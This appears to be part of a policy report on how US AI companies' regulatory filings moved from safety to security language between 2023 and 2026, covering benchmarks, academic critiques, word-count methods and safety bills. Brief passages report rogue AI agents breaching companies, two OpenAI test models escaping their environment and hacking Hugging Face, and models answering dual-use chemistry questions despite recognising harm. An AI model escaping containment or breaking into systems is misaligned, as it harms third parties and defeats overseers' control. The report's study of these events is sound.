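The best evidence that testing survived is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI released in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) traces it to a partnership between Scale and the government's AI Safety Institute, announced in February 2025. The institute had changed its name twice by the benchmark's release, most recently to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

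DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. It measures how much a model would help a novice. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. They were generally about 50 per cent accurate, and the best scored about 67 per cent. Even when models identified that a question might have a harmful use, they usually answered it. DualChem is the kind of dangerous-capability evaluation that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2023, and the government chose chemistry as its subject.

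The new name may also have helped the centre in Congress. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a Republican bill, also by Obernolte, to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). No one can know whether the committee would have backed a body called the AI Safety Institute.

### The academic criticism

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that security language weakens the standards a technology has to meet. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Their argument concerns risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which somebody must act. In the nuclear industry, engineers estimated the risk, and elected representatives and regulators helped decide how much the public should accept. The engineer Chauncey Starr, for example,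 recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks of daily life.

Khlaaf and West argue that no such process has set thresholds for AI, and that companies and AI safety groups have instead used an arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify thresholds of their own. Khlaaf and West call the result "safety revisionism", in which developers borrow terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" from safety engineering but drop the demanding methods behind them. A military buyer might then believe that a system has met a much stricter standard than the one its developer used.

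Khlaaf and West were writing about military uses of AI, and their criticism only partly fits the filings. It fits Anthropic fairly well, because the company dropped the risk threshold it had proposed in 2023, but less so OpenAI, whose 2023 licensing proposal had no defined threshold to weaken. Khlaaf and West would probably agree, since they also distrust the older "AI safety" vocabulary and don't regard it as a standard worth restoring.

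Supporters of security language can reply that nobody can apply a threshold without a way to measure the risk, so it makes sense to protect the testers first. This is a good reply if the thresholds come later, but without them officials may know a great deal about a dangerous model and have no agreed point at which to act.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, addresses the filings more directly. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party means to overtake America by 2030 and Google's remark that policy decisions will determine the outcome of the competition. He presents them as examples of what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this belief depends on three assumptions:

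1. Faster development gives a country a lasting lead.
2. Regulation slows development substantially.
3. A lead gained without safeguards makes the country safer overall.

Abiri rejects all three. He counters the first by citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Lehane also wrote that the lead was narrow and shrinking, but he treated this as a reason to remove state rules. Abiri concludes that a country shouldn't give up permanent safeguards for an advantage that lasts only months.

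A short lead could still matter a great deal if, as Anthropic suggested in 2025, the first country to build very powerful AI gained a decisive advantage. Abiri answers that such a race would push countries to deploy systems they can't control. That is a strong argument against removing safeguards at the very end of a race, but a weaker one against removing a badly designed rule today.

His case against the second assumption is less convincing. He argues that clear rules can help innovation, but his claim that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD" gives the standards too much credit. He acknowledges that much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns the environment, and frontier AI developers may respond to rules quite differently from carmakers.

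Supporters of security language could fairly say that Abiri's real objection is to the race argument. The Forum asked for national security testing without asking anyone to deregulate, and Abiri thinks national security calls for stronger rules, since the threats he lists include bioweapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's filing is harder to defend on these grounds, because Lehane used national security to argue for removing state rules on frontier model security and for fair use, as well as for government testing.

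### Security testing in 2026

Later events support some of the critics' worries about accountability. By November 2026 the renamed centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. Some people hoped this would bring the centre more influence and money, while critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry.

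Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior officials would answer to the National Cyber Director and the director of OSTP. The director of national intelligence also became head of a new federal task force on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The tests became more secret and, in one important case, narrower. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on AI and security that assigned the National Security Agency to run classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Developers could voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework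 for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised a testing framework in August but had still not released it in September. Some secrecy is sensible, because a published test could teach people how to misuse a model or let developers train models to pass it, but the reason for keeping the testing rules secret too is less clear.

The framework tests models' hacking abilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished it weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies. A hacking test can show how well a model breaks into a network when told to, but not whether it would do so without being told, which evaluations for misalignment would try to find out.

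The political reason for avoiding the word "safety" may be weakening. In September 2026 Trump announced an agreement with AI companies that TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) called a voluntary safety pact. OpenAI had by then moved back towards binding rules. In June, a day after Trump's executive order, it proposed compulsory federal evaluations of the most capable models before release, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). It also wanted large developers to hire independent auditors every year. But OpenAI argued that regulators should not decide whether a model could be deployed, so a developer could still release a model that did badly in its evaluation.

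## How much of the change came from the questions asked?

The questions probably explain much of the fall in safety text and most of the new text on energy, chips and copyright. They don't explain why OpenAI stopped proposing licences, because it had already left them out of a March 2024 filing, when NTIA asked directly about risk and mandatory rules. They also don't explain the requests for preemption, and only partly explain the talk of China, since the 2025 notice named neither. Nobody seems to have measured the size of the effect, which would require responses from other organisations that answered in both years.

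### The notices side by side

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) contains 34 questions, nearly all about how to show outsiders that an AI system is "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy". NTIA asked how often audits should happen, what they cost, who should pay, and what records developers should keep. A company could hardly answer without writing about outside checks, so submissions were almost certain to discuss oversight at length.

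OSTP's 29 questions that May covered more ground. Eight were about rights, safety and national security, and seven were about growth and jobs. The rest dealt with civil rights, democracy and public services, except for the last, which was open-ended. In one question, OSTP asked whether voluntary or mandatory oversight would reduce risk, and whether to copy sectors that use "registration, incentives, certification, or licensing".

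OSTP didn't ask any specific questions in 2025. In a notice that the National Science Foundation published on its behalf, it asked for the "highest priority policy actions" on any relevant subject and listed 19 topics as examples (counting "risks, regulation and governance" as one topic).

| Subject | NTIA, April 2023 | OSTP, May 2023 | OSTP, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and assurance | Main subject | One question on oversight | Assurance of model outputs |
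| Licensing or registration | No | Yes | No, but regulation in general |
| National security | Background only | Risks and benefits | Yes |
| China | No | Background only, on chip exports | No |
| Energy | No | Climate effects only | Yes |
| Chips and export controls | No | Background only | Yes |
| Intellectual property | Only its effect on accountability | No | Yes |
| State laws | Whether requirements should be uniform nationwide | No | No |

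Three of the 19 topics in 2025 clearly invited safety content: assurance of model outputs, risks and regulation, and "technical and safety standards". A company that gave every topic equal space would have spent about 16 per cent of its filing on those three. Anthropic gave 20 per cent to safety, Google 8 and OpenAI 2, by the strict count in the previous comparison of filings. The 16 per cent benchmark is crude, because OSTP wanted priorities rather than equal coverage, and a company could also use the regulation topic to argue against regulation. But it suggests that OpenAI wrote less about safety than it would have if it had covered every topic equally.

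The notices also differed in tone. OSTP wanted a plan that would stop "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding back private companies. The White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) described the consultation as a step towards making the United States the "undeniable leader" in AI. A licensing proposal would have fitted the topic "regulation and governance" but clashed with this tone.

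### What did companies bring up themselves?

A company may include prompted content in a filing only because the agency asked for it. Unprompted content is better evidence of the company's own priorities, because it takes up space the company could have used for the agency's topics.

A company's silence on a subject is more informative if the agency listed that subject than if the agency never raised it.

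OSTP's 2025 list included energy, chips, export controls, procurement and intellectual property, so their appearance in that year's filings is weak evidence that the companies had developed new interests. Most of these subjects would have been off topic in a response to NTIA in 2023.

China is a less clear case, though OSTP may have partly prompted the subject. Lehane brought up the Chinese Communist Party in the opening of OpenAI's filing, and OSTP hadn't named China. But OSTP had asked how to keep America dominant, and it is difficult to write about dominance without mentioning the main rival. Lehane also put a quotation from President Trump's order at the top of his letter, so he was clearly writing with the administration's language in mind.

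Preemption was more clearly the companies' own idea. NTIA came closer to raising it in 2023, when it asked whether accountability requirements should be uniform across the United States. But OpenAI and Google requested preemption in 2025, when OSTP's notice didn't mention state laws, so the questions explain almost none of this change.

Some of the safety content in 2023 was unprompted too. NTIA's 34 questions included nothing about licences, registration of training runs, biological weapons or models that copy themselves. NTIA did ask about "enforceable risk thresholds", so Anthropic's proposed threshold was a fairly direct answer. NTIA also asked what a federal AI law should contain, a question that almost any proposal could answer. OpenAI chose to propose a licensing requirement that would cover its own future products.

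OpenAI may have raised licensing in its NTIA filing because OSTP had published a question about it 17 days earlier. But Microsoft included licensing in its July 2023 commitments, which were not a response to any consultation. The two companies' support for licences was therefore at least partly voluntary, so its later disappearance is more significant than if they had only been answering a question.

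### A 35-point fall without any change

Suppose a company always gives 45 per cent of its text to safety when an agency asks about accountability, and 10 per cent when an agency asks for policy ideas in general. If it answers an accountability notice in 2023 and a general one in 2025, the share of its text about safety will fall by 35 percentage points, even though the company's views and habits have not changed. If the agencies had published the notices in the opposite order, the share would have risen by the same amount.

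The remedy is to find other organisations that answered both notices, such as civil society groups, and measure how much their safety content changed. If it fell as well, the notices are a likely reason. The researcher then subtracts the group's change from the company's:

adjusted change = (C₂₀₂₅ − C₂₀₂₃) − (G₂₀₂₅ − G₂₀₂₃)

Here C is the company's safety share in each year and G is the average share in the comparison group. Economists call this method difference in differences.

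Suppose that the civil society groups' average share fell from 50 to 20 per cent, a change of −30 points. The company's adjusted change is then −35 − (−30), or −5 points. Thirty points of its fall match the groups' average fall, and only the other five need an explanation specific to the company. If its share had fallen to zero instead of 10 per cent, the adjusted change would have been −15 points.

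This method assumes that if the company's own priorities had stayed the same, it would have moved by as many points as the comparison group. There are several reasons to doubt that.

An advocacy group may write about its cause whatever the agency asks. EPIC (2023), a privacy and civil liberties organisation, urged OSTP to "center risks, rights, and responsibilities" and not to prioritise aggressive adoption of automated decision-making. If groups like this hardly change their filings when the notice changes, the formula will subtract too little and attribute to the company a change that came from the questions. Much of EPIC's text also wouldn't count as safety content under the strict rule, because it would concern rights, not catastrophic risk. A good comparison group would need to include organisations that wrote about dangerous capabilities in 2023 and had other subjects to write about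 in 2025.

The new administration also affected all respondents at once. Stanford HAI (2025), a university institute with no commercial chatbot, listed four priorities for the Action Plan, with open innovation first, as "a strategic advantage for U.S. competitiveness", and American leadership second. This suggests that the notice and the political climate moved other respondents in the same direction as the companies. It is weak evidence without a matching Stanford filing from 2023, because the institute might have written much the same two years earlier.

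If the comparison groups did soften their language for the Trump administration, the formula would subtract that effect along with the effect of the questions. The result would show whether a company changed more than others, but not how much of the shared change came from the topics and how much from the desire to please officials. To separate the two causes, a researcher would need two different notices from the same administration.

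Subtraction also gives misleading results for companies that start with a low share. A company whose share fell from 20 to 2 per cent lost 18 points. Subtracting the group's change of −30 gives an adjusted change of +12, which suggests that the company became more interested in safety when it had almost dropped the subject. It would be better to compare proportions. The groups in the example kept 40 per cent of their original share, so we would expect the company's share to fall to 8 per cent, but it fell to 2 per cent.

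### How the 40-docket study adjusts for the notice

Tran and colleagues used a more general version of this idea in their November 2026 study of citations in 40 dockets. They adjusted for the notices and for the length of each comment roughly like this:

1. They removed any questions that commenters had copied from the notice, along with footnotes, signatures and standard disclosures, before counting words. Otherwise some of the agency's own text would have counted as the commenter's.
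2. They included the logarithm of each comment's length in their model. Longer comments cite more, and by their estimate a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations.
3. They gave each docket its own baseline.
4. They gave each organisation a baseline too, because some organisations cite heavily wherever they write.

These baselines are "random intercepts", which means the model treats them as draws from a common distribution. It pulls the estimate for a docket with few comments towards the average, which limits the influence of any one odd comment.

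The number of citations depended far more on who was writing than on which notice they were answering. In the model that separates types of evidence, a docket one standard deviation above average draws about 30 per cent more citations than the average docket, while an organisation one standard deviation above average cites about four times as much as the average organisation.

The notices should affect safety content much more than they affect citations, because an organisation can carry the habit of citing sources from one subject to another, while its choice of subjects depends more on what the agency asked. A company with a large legal department might put footnotes in every filing and still have no reason to discuss biological weapons in a response about copyright.

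A researcher applying the method here would classify the text of each comment, replace the citation count with the safety share, and add a term for how much each company changed between the two years. The docket baselines would have to come mainly from other organisations that answered several notices. A good number of these seem to exist, since the 2,664 comments came from 1,799 commenters.

### The two OSTP consultations

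OSTP's two consultations were similar in breadth and format, so comparing them removes part of the problem without any statistics. The 2023 consultation was much smaller, though, with 491 comments according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology.

Google's response to it isn't readily available in full, but MeriTalk described its main points. Google wrote mostly about building a larger federal AI workforce. It wanted Congress to fund a national research resource for AI and the White House to set up a National AI Security and Competitiveness Council to look for gaps in research and development. Google and IBM strongly opposed a single new AI regulator.

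When OSTP asked Google about licensing and oversight in 2023, Google seems to have written mainly about skills and competitiveness, much as it did in 2025. The change therefore appears smaller than a comparison with its NTIA filing would suggest. Google had also shown its preferences in May 2023 without being asked. *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* (Walker, 2023) introduced a Google white paper whose first heading was opportunity, ahead of responsibility and security.

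Google also continued to raise frontier risk in 2025. Even in the short public summary of its Action Plan filing, it called for "protocols and benchmarks" for the risks of frontier systems, to be developed with industry and allied countries.

There are two reasons for caution about the 2023 side. MeriTalk writes for people who work in and around federal technology, so it may have given the workforce section more prominence than Google did. Google also had little need to use its ten pages to cover accountability again, because it had filed with NTIA less than a month before and OSTP had promised to take earlier responses to NTIA into account.

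That promise may also be why full OSTP responses from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are hard to find. A company that had just answered NTIA could reasonably have decided not to write again. Google is therefore the only one of the six for which the OSTP pair provides any real evidence.

### Copyright had its own docket

The U.S. Copyright Office began an inquiry in 2023 with *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, so copyright looks like a new subject in 2025 only if the comparison leaves that inquiry out. The office asked 34 questions, and the first round of responses closed on 30 October, according to *CC Responds to the United States Copyright Office Notice of Inquiry*, a post by Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of free licences.

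Microsoft and its code-sharing site GitHub (2023) filed a joint response that day. In its *Reply Comments* (2023), dated 6 December, the Association of American Publishers declared its "forceful opposition" to "flawed and inaccurate assertions" by some technology companies and their investors.

OpenAI kept working on intellectual property in 2024. Its *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting Regarding Copyright Office Artificial Intelligence Study* (2024) records a 30-minute meeting with the Copyright Office on 28 May, to which the company sent its head of intellectual property and a senior policy official. The meeting took place more than eight months before OSTP put intellectual property on its list.

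The companies were therefore already arguing about copyright with some officials while discussing safety with others. In 2025 they had to cover both subjects in one filing.

The measured fall in safety content can depend heavily on which 2023 filings are counted. Suppose a hypothetical company sent NTIA ten pages in 2023, four of them on safety, and sent the Copyright Office ten pages with nothing on safety. Safety took up 40 per cent of the NTIA filing but only 20 per cent of the two combined. If the company then sent OSTP 15 pages in 2025, with a page and a half on safety, the share was 10 per cent. That is 30 points lower than in the NTIA filing, but only 10 points lower than in all its 2023 filings.

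Adding up the filings could understate the companies' focus on safety, because the Copyright Office had no reason to ask about dangerous capabilities, and a very long legal argument there would dominate the total. But the NTIA docket alone almost certainly overstates how much of their lobbying in 2023 was about safety.

### OpenAI's comment of March 2024

The best evidence on OpenAI comes from 2024, when President Biden was still in office. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) asked about the risks of releasing a model's weights, and about security threats, evaluations, safeguards and thresholds based on computing power. It also asked for views on regulation that was "either voluntary or mandatory", so a company that still wanted licences for powerful models could easily have proposed them in its response.

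OpenAI wrote at length about catastrophic risk. By a rough count, about half of its 2,100-word submission counts as safety content under the strict rule, compared with 29 per cent of its 2023 comment. OpenAI said that under its own policy, it would not deploy a model it rated as a high or critical risk unless safeguards brought the risk down to medium, and it would not train a critical-risk model without them.

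It also wrote that developers should assess any highly capable model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more to build, and add safeguards before release if the risk was high. It opposed expecting the same of smaller models, because an assessment could use up a large part of their budget and they were much less likely to cause a catastrophe. For risks that would spread anyway, it wanted society to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and giving infrastructure operators early access to new models.

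OpenAI did not propose a licence here or say that the law should require the assessments it proposed, and it "strongly" supported the AI Safety Institute's voluntary approach. It also described the danger more cautiously, writing that there was not yet enough evidence either to rule out catastrophic risks or to be certain that they were imminent.

OpenAI's safety share therefore rose between 2023 and 2024 while its support for binding rules disappeared. The share seems to have depended on the question asked. OpenAI wrote at length about dangerous models when NTIA asked about them, but mostly about other subjects when OSTP asked a much broader question. Its later response to OSTP about AI and science fits the same pattern. There it recommended four "pillars": skills, data, infrastructure and access to frontier systems for scientists. Safety is not among them, but because the consultation was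 about speeding up research, very little can be inferred about the company from that omission.

The questions asked don't explain why the licensing proposal disappeared. It was absent in 2024 even though NTIA had asked about mandatory rules, and this was before the Trump administration could have discouraged it. The questions don't explain the change in how OpenAI discussed China either. When NTIA asked in 2024 how open models affected national security, OpenAI referred only to "countries of concern", but in 2025 it named China in its opening sentences.

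OpenAI may have left out licensing for more innocent reasons. NTIA's consultation was about open weights, and OpenAI may have thought a general licensing scheme was out of scope. Biden's order had also begun to require reports on the largest training runs, which partly met the need for a registry. But the order didn't require a licence, and OpenAI's 2023 proposal covered future highly capable models whether or not anyone released their weights. Microsoft (2024) answered the same notice on the same day as OpenAI, so its comment is a similar test of whether its support for licensing had lasted.

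## Do word counts show what companies care about?

Word counts are fairly good evidence of what a company emphasised in one filing, weaker evidence of what it was lobbying for, and poor evidence of what it cared about. Under the strict rule, OpenAI's safety share in 2025 was a tenth of Anthropic's, but the two companies tied when researchers scored how well they had kept their 2023 promises to the White House. The counts fit the companies' positions on safety laws much better. For example, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, while OpenAI asked the state not to add requirements of its own.

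### From words to priorities

Anyone who takes a falling word count as a sign that a company cares less about safety is making three inferences:

1. The words show what the company emphasised in the filing.
2. The emphasis shows what the company most wanted from the government.
3. What the company wanted from the government shows what matters to the company.

Word counts can be a poor guide to what a company cares about when a word has several meanings, one filing is longer than another, or a short passage contains a major concession.

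The second can fail because a filing is only one way to lobby. Axios reported in March 2025 that Lehane had been at the White House the week before and had met administration officials many times about AI policy. Outsiders don't know what he emphasised in those meetings. A company may also leave a subject to a trade association, or write about it mainly because the agency asked about it.

The third inference is the weakest. A company can test its models carefully and still oppose a law that requires the tests, or it can support a licensing requirement mainly to hold back competitors.

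Small doubts about each step add up. If a reader is 80 per cent confident in each of three inferences, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three hold is 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). These figures are invented for illustration. A company might have stopped caring about safety even if its word counts are bad evidence that it has.

### The same words with other meanings

A search for safety content would return false matches for several words in OpenAI's 2025 filing. For example, Lehane used forms of "align" five times, but the filing never discusses whether a model pursues the goals people intend. He wanted as much of the world as possible to be "aligned to democratic values", and he wrote about countries aligned with the Chinese Communist Party and about "CCP-aligned" infrastructure. The other two uses concern the aims of copyright law and the needs of local industries.

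In OpenAI's 2025 filing, "license" appears twice, both times in a bullet about keeping certain exceptions to export licensing. Someone who found the word in both the 2023 and 2025 filings might conclude that the company still wanted licences for powerful models.

Lehane used "evaluation framework" to refer to benchmarks such as MMLU, not tests for dangerous capabilities. He wanted them used in approving AI tools for federal agencies. He used forms of "evaluate" six times, and only one clearly concerns the dangers of frontier models. The others refer to tasks such as checking foreign models for back doors, judging whether a country deserves a better export tier, and considering ways for agencies to buy software. Even counts of "risk" are unreliable, because the word is part of FedRAMP's full name, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program.

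Word counts are also sometimes wrong. Platformer found "safety" once in OpenAI's filing, but the word appears three times. One is in the name of the AI Safety Institute. The other two are in a bullet point where OpenAI asks the government to represent American companies in "safety and security standards bodies" and to encourage foreign regulators to adopt "pro-growth safety and security policies". The higher count is no better as evidence of concern about catastrophe.

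A search can also miss safety content. Lehane's proposal for testing models on secure federal premises doesn't contain the word "safety", although it is one of the few passages that meet the strict rule. Reading each passage avoids most of these mistakes, but different readers may judge the same passage differently.

### Length and strength

Suppose a company includes the same 900 words about dangerous capabilities and outside testing in two filings. Those words make up 45 per cent of a 2,000-word filing but only 15 per cent of a 6,000-word one. An official reading either filing gets the same arguments and requests on these topics. Both measures are accurate, but the word count is the same in each filing while the share is 30 percentage points lower in the longer one.

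The real filings differ in length by almost as much. OpenAI's more than doubled and Anthropic's roughly halved, so the two companies' cuts to safety content look similar in raw words but very different as shares of each filing.

Safety's share of the word count is more informative when a company fills its page limit, as OpenAI did in 2025. Anthropic left five pages unused, so its share doesn't show that it gave up safety content to make room for energy or chips.

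Neither measure reflects how strong a proposal is. In 2023 OpenAI wrote about 860 words on its system cards, red teaming, automated evaluations and usage policies, all practices it had chosen and could abandon. It wrote about 240 words on registration and licensing, in which it supported a government power that could have stopped it from building its next model.

A sentence in which a company agreed to a licensing requirement would be better evidence of what regulation it would tolerate than all 860 words about its own practices. But a 25-word sentence would make up only 0.5 per cent of a 5,000-word filing.

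However, a single sentence is easy to write. A company that works out the details of a rule has probably thought about what complying would involve. Anthropic's long account of registration in 2023 was therefore better evidence of what it cared about than a brief statement of support would have been.

### Writing for a particular government

Companies write filings to persuade particular officials, and so choose requests those officials might grant and arguments they might like.

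Lehane openly tailored OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration. He quoted Vice President Vance's hope that AI would make people "more productive, more prosperous, and more free", and wrote that OpenAI agreed with the administration that AI creates prosperity and freedom "worth fighting for". He supported data centre funding methods the administration had already proposed, and suggested modelling new economic zones partly on the "Opportunity Zones" from Trump's first term. He might well have made similar requests of another president, but he would have been unlikely to present them this way.

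OpenAI sounded more alarmed in its public writing. Its post *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) called the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "potentially catastrophic". Eight months earlier, Lehane's filing had described the approach of artificial general intelligence almost entirely as an opportunity. OpenAI could have changed its mind in that time, but it seems more likely that it was writing for different readers.

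Companies may also have tailored their 2023 filings to the administration. OpenAI asked for licensing when the White House was asking about licences, and a month after Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency and independent audits. If OpenAI played down its concern about catastrophe for the Trump administration, it may also have exaggerated that concern for the Biden administration. The fall in safety content could then overstate how much the company's beliefs changed.

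### What did Lehane say about OpenAI's motives?

Lehane gave a more direct explanation when Axios interviewed him in March 2025. He said the administration was focused on economic competitiveness and national security, and that "our work stream is intersecting with where the administration is going". He also described a worldwide "vibe shift" as people learned more about AI, and said, "Maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity." He said companies like OpenAI had become "pretty comfortable" with how they were deploying the technology responsibly.

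Lehane therefore gave two reasons. The first, that OpenAI was working on what the government wanted, supports the view that the filing was written for its audience. The second, that OpenAI was less worried than before, supports the simpler view that the company's priorities had changed, and it matches the text counts. He didn't say that OpenAI was pursuing its old safety agenda under another name.

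This is the best direct evidence of motive, but there is a lot it doesn't prove:

- Lehane was talking to a journalist in the week of the filing, so the interview was itself part of the effort to persuade people.
- He ran OpenAI's global affairs team. His remarks don't show what its board or its safety researchers thought.
- He said the company was comfortable with how it was deploying AI, but the licence it had supported in 2023 was for future models that would be much more capable.
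- OpenAI had already dropped the licence by March 2024, so a wish to suit the Trump administration can't be the original reason.

People still doubt OpenAI's motives when it writes about policy. In April 2026 the company published a 13-page paper on preparing society for superintelligence, and critics called its ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). If a company's explanation of its motives isn't enough, the obvious alternative is to look at what it did.

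### Safety frameworks and the White House promises

All six companies had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that tests frontier models. In these policies, developers typically say which capabilities would be dangerous, how they will test for them, and what they will do if they find them. All six set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and all except Amazon also set conditions for halting its development.

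These policies cover risks that rarely appear in the 2025 filings. OpenAI's covers AI that improves itself, Microsoft's covers advanced autonomy, and Google's covers misalignment. Meta's filing never used the word "safety", but in its framework Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached a critical risk threshold if the company couldn't reduce the risk. Anyone who judged these companies only by their filings would underestimate how much work they were doing on catastrophic risk.

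But a framework is a promise that the company writes itself and can change. It is also weaker evidence of voluntary concern now, because SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow one.

Another check is whether the companies kept their 2023 White House commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each company had done what it promised. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 83 per cent, Google scored 80, and Meta and Amazon scored 67. The average for all 16 signatories was 52.

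These scores don't follow the text counts. OpenAI and Anthropic tied, although Anthropic had the higher safety share in both years. Only these two companies earned the points for red teaming that covered every type of risk in the commitments and for sharing information with the government, which they did through their agreements with the AI Safety Institute. Both questions are close to the definition of safety content used here, and Google earned neither point.

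Wang and colleagues could not have detected a later decline, because they gathered evidence only up to the end of 2024, before the Action Plan filings. They relied on what companies disclosed, and they gave credit for a helpful step even if the company also did something that worked against the commitment. Many of the 30 questions were about other subjects, such as watermarks and education. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

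### Positions on safety bills

A company's position on a bill is usually better evidence of what it cares about than a general statement about safety, because the bill contains specific duties that the company may soon have to comply with. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, has published a list of these positions.

Companies' positions on California's SB 1047 fit their filings quite well. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, cautiously supported it after it was amended. OpenAI argued that requirements such as outside evaluations and incident reports would hinder innovation. That same year, it left licensing out of its filing on open-weight models.

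There is also reason to doubt the 2023 filings. OpenAI proposed licensing to NTIA that year, but it also lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. It argued that models such as GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for specific uses. This was consistent with the licensing proposal, which covered only future models, but an official who had read only the NTIA comment would probably have overestimated how much regulation OpenAI wanted.

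In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53 as a "trust-but-verify" approach. The institute lists OpenAI as having no public stance on the bill, but later press reports say OpenAI opposed it. The institute also quotes a letter in which OpenAI urged Governor Newsom to harmonise with federal and global rules instead of adding separate state requirements. SB 53 added such requirements, so "opposed" seems the fairer description. The letter is also consistent with OpenAI's request for preemption in March 2025.

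Google and Meta are harder to judge. TechNet, a trade group that represents Google, opposed SB 53, and the institute found no public stance from Meta. In New York, groups linked to both companies opposed the RAISE Act. The institute lists no position on that bill for OpenAI or Anthropic, though Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, criticised it. A trade group's opposition is weak evidence about any one member, because some members may disagree with it and others may prefer to have the group oppose a bill on their behalf.

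OpenAI later changed its position on SB 53. In July 2026, two models it was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no state disclosure rule applied to the incident and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. In August, the company asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents.

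OpenAI wanted a narrow definition of those incidents, covering conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and expose that party's confidential information. A model that escaped without threatening anyone else's data might not count. Even so, OpenAI was asking a state to regulate frontier model security more strictly, 17 months after asking the federal government to override state rules on the same subject.

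### Weakened pledges in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the outside evidence that best matches the fall in safety content. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory) and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did.

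Anthropic stopped asking for a legal duty to halt unsafe releases at least nine months before it weakened its own promise to pause. It proposed the duty in 2023 and had dropped the idea by March 2025. METR's comparison that December still used version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, and the July index calls on the company to reverse version 3.0's retreat on pausing. The order may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a dropped request can be an early sign of a change in company policy.

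Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, the group whose staff criticised Anthropic's draft bill. The grades may therefore be harsh. The finding about pledges depends less on the reviewers' opinions, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's policy.

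The institute also found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) did not match the companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. OpenAI's filing may therefore understate its work on safety while its public statements overstate it, so counting the words on its website as well as those in its filings wouldn't solve the problem.

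The table compares the strict count with three outside checks. A blank cell means no figure or position is readily available. The index did not grade Microsoft or Amazon.

| Company | Strict safety share, 2025 | White House commitments, to end of 2024 | Safety index, July 2026 | SB 53 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20% | 83% | C+ | Endorsed it |
| Google | 8% | 80% | C | Trade group opposed it |
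| OpenAI | 2% | 83% | C | Asked for no separate state requirements |
| Microsoft | | 83% | | |
| Meta | | 67% | D+ | No public stance |
| Amazon | | 67% | | |

Anthropic comes first or joint first in every column. Of the other two companies with a text share, Google has the higher share, but OpenAI scored slightly higher on the White House commitments and in the index, where it had 2.28 points to Google's 2.01. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is also much larger in the text counts than in their scores for safety practices, which are close.

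Three companies are too few to calculate a useful correlation, but the word counts seem to reflect which rules a company would accept more than how carefully it tests its models. That makes sense, because a filing is mostly a list of requests to the government.

### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

OpenAI's wording changed again in September 2026. It asked Congress for mandatory national rules that would depend on a model's capabilities, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI wanted testing protocols, independent assessments, incident reports and evaluation "gates" before deployment. A gate could mean that a regulator has to approve the model, or only that the developer has to finish its tests. OpenAI probably meant the second, because in June it had argued against letting regulators decide whether a model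 could be deployed.

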